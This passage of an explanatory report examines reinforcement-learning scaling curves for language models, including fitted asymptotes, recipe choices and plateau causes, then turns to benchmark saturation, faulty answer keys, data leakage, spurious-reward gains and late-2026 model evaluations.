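C is the compute spent so far, in GPU-hours, and R₀ is the accuracy at the start. A is the asymptote, the accuracy at which the curve levels off. Cmid is the compute at which accuracy is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Late in a run, each doubling of compute divides the remaining distance to A by about 2ᴮ, so the distance halves if B is 1.

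Suppose that two runs both start at 0.3 with B = 1. Run one has A = 0.6 and Cmid = 10,000, and run two has A = 0.7 and Cmid = 40,000:

| GPU-hours | Run one | Run two |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.450 | 0.380 |
| 40,000 | 0.540 | 0.500 |
| 80,000 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| 160,000 | 0.582 | 0.620 |
| 320,000 | 0.591 | 0.656 |

Anyone who stopped both runs at 40,000 GPU-hours would pick the wrong one. Early speed does not predict the final level.

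Khatri and colleagues found that a run with a larger batch size, the number of solutions used for each update, improved more slowly but had a higher estimated asymptote. With 768 solutions, the run took about 2,500 GPU-hours to make half its gain and had an estimated asymptote of 0.610. With 2,048 solutions, it took about 10,900 GPU-hours and had an estimated asymptote of 0.645.

### Which choices raised the final level

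Three runs of the same recipe gave asymptotes within 0.015 of one another, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise. Several changes had larger effects:

| Change | Asymptote before | Asymptote after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Output limit raised from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Batch size raised from 768 to 2,048 solutions | 0.610 | 0.645 |
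| A larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 0.610 | 0.710 |

Scout also passed the smaller model's final performance with only a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute.

More precise arithmetic raised the apparent performance ceiling by nine points by correcting a numerical fault that has little to do with reasoning. One program samples the solutions and another updates the model, and rounding errors made the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. The update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so even small differences distorted it.

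The loss function also affected the asymptote. CISPO and GSPO, which limit the size of updates differently from DAPO's loss, reached clearly higher asymptotes. DAPO's own asymptote moved when Khatri and colleagues changed its clipping threshold. Leaving silent groups out of the average also raised the asymptote, as did dropping a problem from training once the model solved it at least 90 per cent of the time.

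Other choices, such as how the algorithm averages the loss over tokens and solutions and how it scales the advantages, mostly changed speed. Speed was also the main benefit of PipelineRL, which runs sampling and training side by side so that neither waits for the other. The sources aren't entirely consistent about which choices affect efficiency and which affect the asymptote. The paper's abstract and the conference slides by Khatri and colleagues list the choice of training problems under efficiency, but the paper attributes a higher asymptote in its main experiments to retiring easy problems. It also states in an appendix that PipelineRL raises the asymptote.

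Part of the confusion probably arises because the effects overlap. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The asymptote stayed within the margin of error every time. Even removing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still hurt Scout. Several of the fixes seem to prevent the same kinds of instability, so each matters less when the others are in place.

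### How well early results predicted the longest run

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours had an asymptote of 0.645, and the rest of the run followed the curve closely. A fit to the whole run gave an asymptote of 0.655.

This test is less demanding than it sounds. With the published values (B = 1.70 and Cmid = 10,909), the run had made 93 per cent of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 per cent by the end. The second half added at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy, so a forecast of no change would also have been close. The forecast for Scout was somewhat harder, since it went from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, or from about 90 to 98 per cent of the gain.

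The choice of formula affected the estimated asymptote more than the forecast suggests. Researchers usually fit pretraining results with a power law, which here would be R = A − D/Cᴮ, with D a constant. Fitted to the same first half of the run, the power law predicted an asymptote of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the results before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered this estimate to 0.74, whereas the S-shaped curve gave 0.645 with or without them. This stability is a good reason to prefer the S-shaped curve for this run. But the two formulas become nearly identical at high compute, so their estimates differ only because most of the data come from earlier in the run. An estimated asymptote depends partly on the formula unless the run has clearly begun to flatten.

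The level at which performance plateaus also depends on the test. Small-batch runs stopped improving on other benchmarks while their accuracy on the 1,000 held-out problems was still rising.

Some runs got worse instead of levelling off. When 10 to 15 per cent of solutions hit the length limit, training usually became unstable and did not recover by itself. A run with DeepSeek's GRPO recipe broke down in this way after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

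### Why a run flattens

One cause is that the problems stop providing a training signal. As the model improves, more groups provide no signal because every attempt is right, while groups for the hardest problems still provide none because every attempt is wrong. Average accuracy could settle near 60 per cent because the model always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest. Removing the easy problems saves compute but does not help the model solve the others. Joining solved problems into harder ones, as in *Composition-RL*, gives the model new problems that it does not always solve.

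Outputs also become less varied. Entropy fell during training in all of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, and a model that keeps repeating one approach is less likely to find a better one. However, the runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 lost entropy at almost the same rate per step, and the one with the larger batch did much better on other benchmarks, so lost variety may contribute to a plateau but doesn't determine where it lies.

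The supply of problems is finite as well, so more compute means more passes over the same ones. At 16 attempts per problem, the 7,400 steps of the longest run amount to about 18 passes. This much repetition may not be very harmful. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites experiments on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in which up to 25 passes over the same problems worked nearly as well as using new ones. But ScaleRL retires easy problems, so it repeats the remaining hard ones more often than the average.

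Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the plateau in these runs. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) derives the plateau mathematically as a fixed point of the training dynamics, a state in which further updates no longer change the result.

The asymptote A therefore depends on the set of problems as well as on the recipe and the starting model. As the slides rightly warn, one "cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer", but one can change the recipe, add harder problems or start from a better model. In small chess models, Shen and colleagues found that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, strongly predicted accuracy after a given amount of reinforcement learning (the absolute rank correlation was between 0.93 and 0.99). Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster. Pretraining loss also predicted the estimated asymptote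 for the 20-million-parameter model, the only one with long enough runs. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same link between pretraining loss and later accuracy in mathematics.

### A straight line instead of an S

Several groups fitted a simpler law in 2026, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount:

R(C) = R_ref + b × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

Here R_ref is the accuracy at a reference amount of compute C_ref, and b is the gain in accuracy per tenfold increase in compute. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports this pattern for its Muse Spark model. Both pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and accuracy on held-out tasks also rose smoothly. Meta concludes that the model became more reliable without losing variety, but 16 attempts are too few to rule out a loss of coverage.

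A straight line can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. But over a short range it is almost impossible to distinguish from an S-shaped curve, which is nearly straight around its midpoint. The table compares run one from the earlier example with the line that touches it at 10,000 GPU-hours, 0.45 + 0.1727 × log₁₀(C / 10,000):

| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
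|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| 20,000 | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| 40,000 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| 160,000 | 0.582 | 0.658 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.597 | 0.795 |

Between 5,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours, the two differ by at most about 0.2 percentage points, far less than the noise between runs. At a million GPU-hours, they differ by 20 points. The line would pass 100 per cent at about 15 million GPU-hours.

Cheng and colleagues ran this comparison on their two Qwen models. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, where the fits were often nearly indistinguishable, and then continued training to step 350, which took almost twice the compute. The scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. Those of the model also trained on programming flattened, so the straight line increasingly overestimated them. Both laws gave good forecasts for mathematics but less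 reliable ones for programming and planning. Each model was trained only once, so it isn't clear whether the added programming problems caused the flattening.

They also derive both laws from their theory of strategy choice, in the simplified case of a single training problem. Each law stays within 1 per cent of the theoretical curve as long as the probability of choosing a working strategy changes by no more than 30 percentage points. Because this range is limited, the laws are weak evidence about where training would end.

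The bend also depends on how researchers measure progress. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents, not language models, and compared their average game score with an Elo rating, as in chess, based on which of two agents scored higher on the same game levels. Elo has no maximum, and it rose by 224 to 241 points with each tenfold increase in compute. Forecasts of Elo stayed accurate at up to 100 times the compute, while the average score did not extrapolate well. Language models trained on mathematics have no obvious equivalent to this rating, but one that gave more credit for harder problems might keep rising after average accuracy had flattened.

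### What the leading laboratories reported in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that laboratories use pretraining loss to compare models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the proposal in December but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage, so it misses any progress made there (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

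*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, another reasoning model, yet scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of unintended behaviour.

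OpenAI's own loss figures suggest the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and infers that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens along the way, which can affect the loss.

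These numbers also allow a rough guess at the returns to compute. The index rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 and by another 6.5 from o1 to o3, which OpenAI trained with more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1. Either law could fit these gains, because two steps are too few to show whether the curve bends. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Some of that gain must also come from the long reasoning that o1 and o3 write before they answer, which uses extra compute on every question.

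Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the pace of progress to April 2024 and says this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. But OpenAI didn't release o1 until that September, so the first months of the faster trend probably had other causes.

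## Benchmarks close to their maximum score

A model's score can stop rising because training has stalled or because the model already answers nearly all the test's questions correctly. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level any model has reached. By this definition, nearly half of 60 widely used language benchmarks are saturated.

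Scores can bunch together near the top for four reasons. The models may have mastered the problems, or errors in the answer key may keep every score below 100 per cent. The training data may have included the problems or close variants of them. Training may also have fitted the models to one type of problem. Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping test questions private made little difference to saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

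### How little separates scores near the top

If a model answers a share s of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(s(1 − s)/n). On a 30-question contest such as AIME, each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a score of 95 per cent has a standard error of about 4 points.

Suppose one model's true accuracy is 95 per cent and another's is 97.5 per cent. The second makes half as many mistakes, which matters a great deal to anyone relying on its answers, but the scores differ by only 2.5 points:

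| Questions | Value of one question | Standard error at 95% | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3 points | 4.0 points | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 1.0 point | 2.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 500 | 0.2 points | 1.0 point | 1.2 points |

A benchmark needs about 440 questions for a 2.5-point difference between models to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. Comparing the models question by question reduces this number somewhat. Averaging over many attempts reduces sampling noise, but not the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions.

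Akhtar and colleagues turn this reasoning into an index, exp(−(d/SE)²), where d is the difference between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models and SE is its standard error. A value of 1 means the models are indistinguishable. When calculating SE, they replace the number of questions with its square root so that very large benchmarks don't look too precise. On 500 questions, the index is 0.89 for scores of 97 and 95 per cent, and even higher, at 0.98, for scores of 42 and 40 per cent. The index therefore measures how hard it is to tell the top models apart, and a high value doesn't show that they have mastered the task.

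### Wrong answer keys

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. On the three drawn from existing exercises and exams, the auditors examined 152 apparent failures by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and found the model at fault in only four. In one of the others, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the grading program scored the answer zero even though it was equivalent to the key's √6P/18.

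On the three benchmarks written by experts, the scores of GPT-5.6-Sol also rose after the audit:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The HLE-Physics result needs some caution because the auditors looked only at questions that the model had failed on every attempt, and removed the flawed ones. Flawed questions that it passed would have stayed in. If the model had scored zero on all 86 missing questions, removing them would by itself have raised its score to 82 per cent. CMT-Benchmark gives a fairer comparison, because the physicists kept 49 of the 50 questions, repaired 29 of them and used the same grader before and after.

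A faulty checker can also limit scores, even when the answer key is right. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers on MATH-500, so a perfect model would have scored below 90 per cent. During training, the same kind of error withholds rewards from correct solutions. In another experiment they cite, correcting such errors raised the trained model's score from 51.8 to 54.5 per cent.

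### Problems the model has already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for leaked problems by giving models only the first 60 per cent of each question. They then counted how often a model completed the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
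| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also answered 53.6 per cent of the shortened MATH-500 questions correctly without being shown the endings. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2 per cent of them word for word.

Many of the experiments described earlier used Qwen2.5 models and MATH-500, so some of the base models' high coverage on that benchmark may come from recall. Leakage is less likely to explain the 9-point lead of Yue and colleagues' base model on Minerva, because Wu and colleagues found almost no word-for-word recall there. However, a model can remember a solution without being able to recite the question.

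### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers raised the score by about 24 points. The same methods often failed on Llama and OLMo models.

Random rewards do not depend on whether an answer is right, so on average they should push equally for and against every solution. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping rule. Suppose the rule limits each rise in a token's probability to a fifth of its current value. A token at 10 per cent reaches the limit at 12 per cent, but one at 85 per cent can never reach it, because the limit would be 102 per cent. On balance, this favours habits that the model already has. One habit in Qwen2.5-Math is to write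 solutions as computer code without running it. The frequency of this habit, which is associated with higher accuracy in these models, rose from 65 to over 90 per cent.

Some of the gain may have come from measuring the starting model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised results. Most of the papers reported much too low a score for the starting model, and some trained models did worse than a properly tested starting model. Wu and colleagues likewise found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain only brought it up to the score it could already reach without the chat template.

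Wu and colleagues then trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have leaked into its training data. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, showed no reliable gain with random ones, and quickly got worse with reversed ones. They concluded that random rewards had improved its MATH-500 score by helping it retrieve memorised answers.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found evidence for this inside the model. They traced the recall to a few middle layers and could raise or lower the score on leaked problems by strengthening or weakening particular neurons there. On LiveMathBench, the model improved slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, which better formatting would explain.

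But leakage can't explain every case. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They calculated that the clipping effect is too weak to cause these gains directly. They suggest that random rewards harm a more accurate model less because it has fewer wrong answers to reinforce.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that idea on synthetic arithmetic with two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training. They trained both on the same solutions with the same random rewards, 16 times each. With solutions written by the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. The difference must therefore lie in what each checkpoint was ready to learn.

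Their most striking result is a run that went from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent, but the average gain in that group of runs was only 4.5 points. Picking the best run by its test score also uses knowledge of the right answers, which the rewards were meant to exclude. The averages are better evidence, and they suggest that random rewards can sometimes bring out a skill the model nearly has. In the published version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend testing several model families and including a control run with random rewards.

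### Training on the test itself

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked whether a separate test set still measures generalisation. They ran GRPO on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, once on a benchmark's training problems and once on its test problems, and scored both versions on the test. They define the oracle performance gap as

gap = (accuracy after training on the test set − accuracy after training on the training set) / accuracy after training on the test set

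For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was below 1 per cent on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before training | 10% of the training set | Full training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 73.6% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 88.8% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.1% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

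This could mean that the model learned methods that work equally well on new problems, or that the two sets are so alike that training on one is as good as training on the other. Chen and colleagues favour the second explanation.

The small gap may also be due to how reinforcement learning works. After training on the MATH test itself, the model still got 26 per cent of the questions wrong, whereas a model that had memorised the answers would score close to 100 per cent. The model attempts each problem five times, and GRPO provides no training signal if every attempt fails, even when the problem is on the test. The score after training on the test set is therefore not a true upper limit.

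Chen and colleagues point out that SFT produced much larger gaps, such as 35 per cent on MATH. But the model scored 42.0 per cent after SFT on the training set and 64.2 per cent after SFT on the test set. Both scores are below its original 68.8 per cent, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the benchmark.

They used three stress tests to look for weaknesses that the ordinary scores might hide. In the first, they sorted mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each. Average scores were nearly the same, but the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the hardest level rose from 52 to 64 per cent on the problems it had practised and only from 50.0 to 52.5 per cent on new problems of that level. The 3-billion-parameter model showed the opposite pattern, gaining 3 points on practised problems and 25 on new ones, so the two models do not show a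 consistent failure to generalise. The scores on new problems move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that each level had only about 40 of them.

The second test measured whether the benefit of training extends to less similar problems. Chen and colleagues trained models on 2,000 similar problems, then tested them on five groups of 80 problems, each less like the training problems in wording and subject than the one before. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the closest group and 1.25 on the fourth, but lost 2.5 on the last. The decline is plausible, but a loss of two problems in 80 doesn't show that training made the model worse.

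In the third test, each problem stated a false rule that the model had to follow. One rule put subtraction before multiplication. Under that rule, the numerator of (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0 is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6, so the answer is 3, but the model used the ordinary order and answered 1. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8 per cent on ordinary problems and 41.2 per cent on the altered ones. Chen and colleagues didn't report the untrained model's score on the altered problems, so the effect of reinforcement learning on this weakness is unknown.

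These tests show that a high MATH score doesn't guarantee flexible reasoning, but they don't show why the gap is so small. One clue is that a tenth of the training problems gave most of the gain on every benchmark except GSM8K (second column of figures in the table). This suggests that the models quickly learned something general, such as the expected form of an answer.

### What the leading models had mastered by late 2026

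The best evidence of mastery comes from new problems with carefully checked answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them when it could search the web and run programs, and 46 without web search. Several of its answers appeared wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions and confirmed the model's.

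Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once, and Astra's score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 89 and 99.9 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems, all of which Astra also solved. If the two models were equally good, the same model would solve all three of the problems on which they differed a quarter of the time. Leakage is also possible, because some experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions.

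The problems require extending known results with known techniques. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, which also requires choosing good questions and turning them into calculations. A near-perfect score on them means that the model has mastered one important part of this research.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes FrontierMath as a set of 300 mathematics questions, ranging from upper-undergraduate level to problems that challenge even Fields medallists. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best score as 2 per cent at the start of the 2025 forecasts it reviews and 40.7 per cent at the end of that year. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, reports that the best score had reached 94 per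 cent by September. That leaves about 18 questions, too few to measure much further progress.

As with the open problems solved in 2026, these scores don't show how much of the progress came from reinforcement learning.

Scores on other tests are still well below the maximum. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly every physics problem, scored about 21 per cent.
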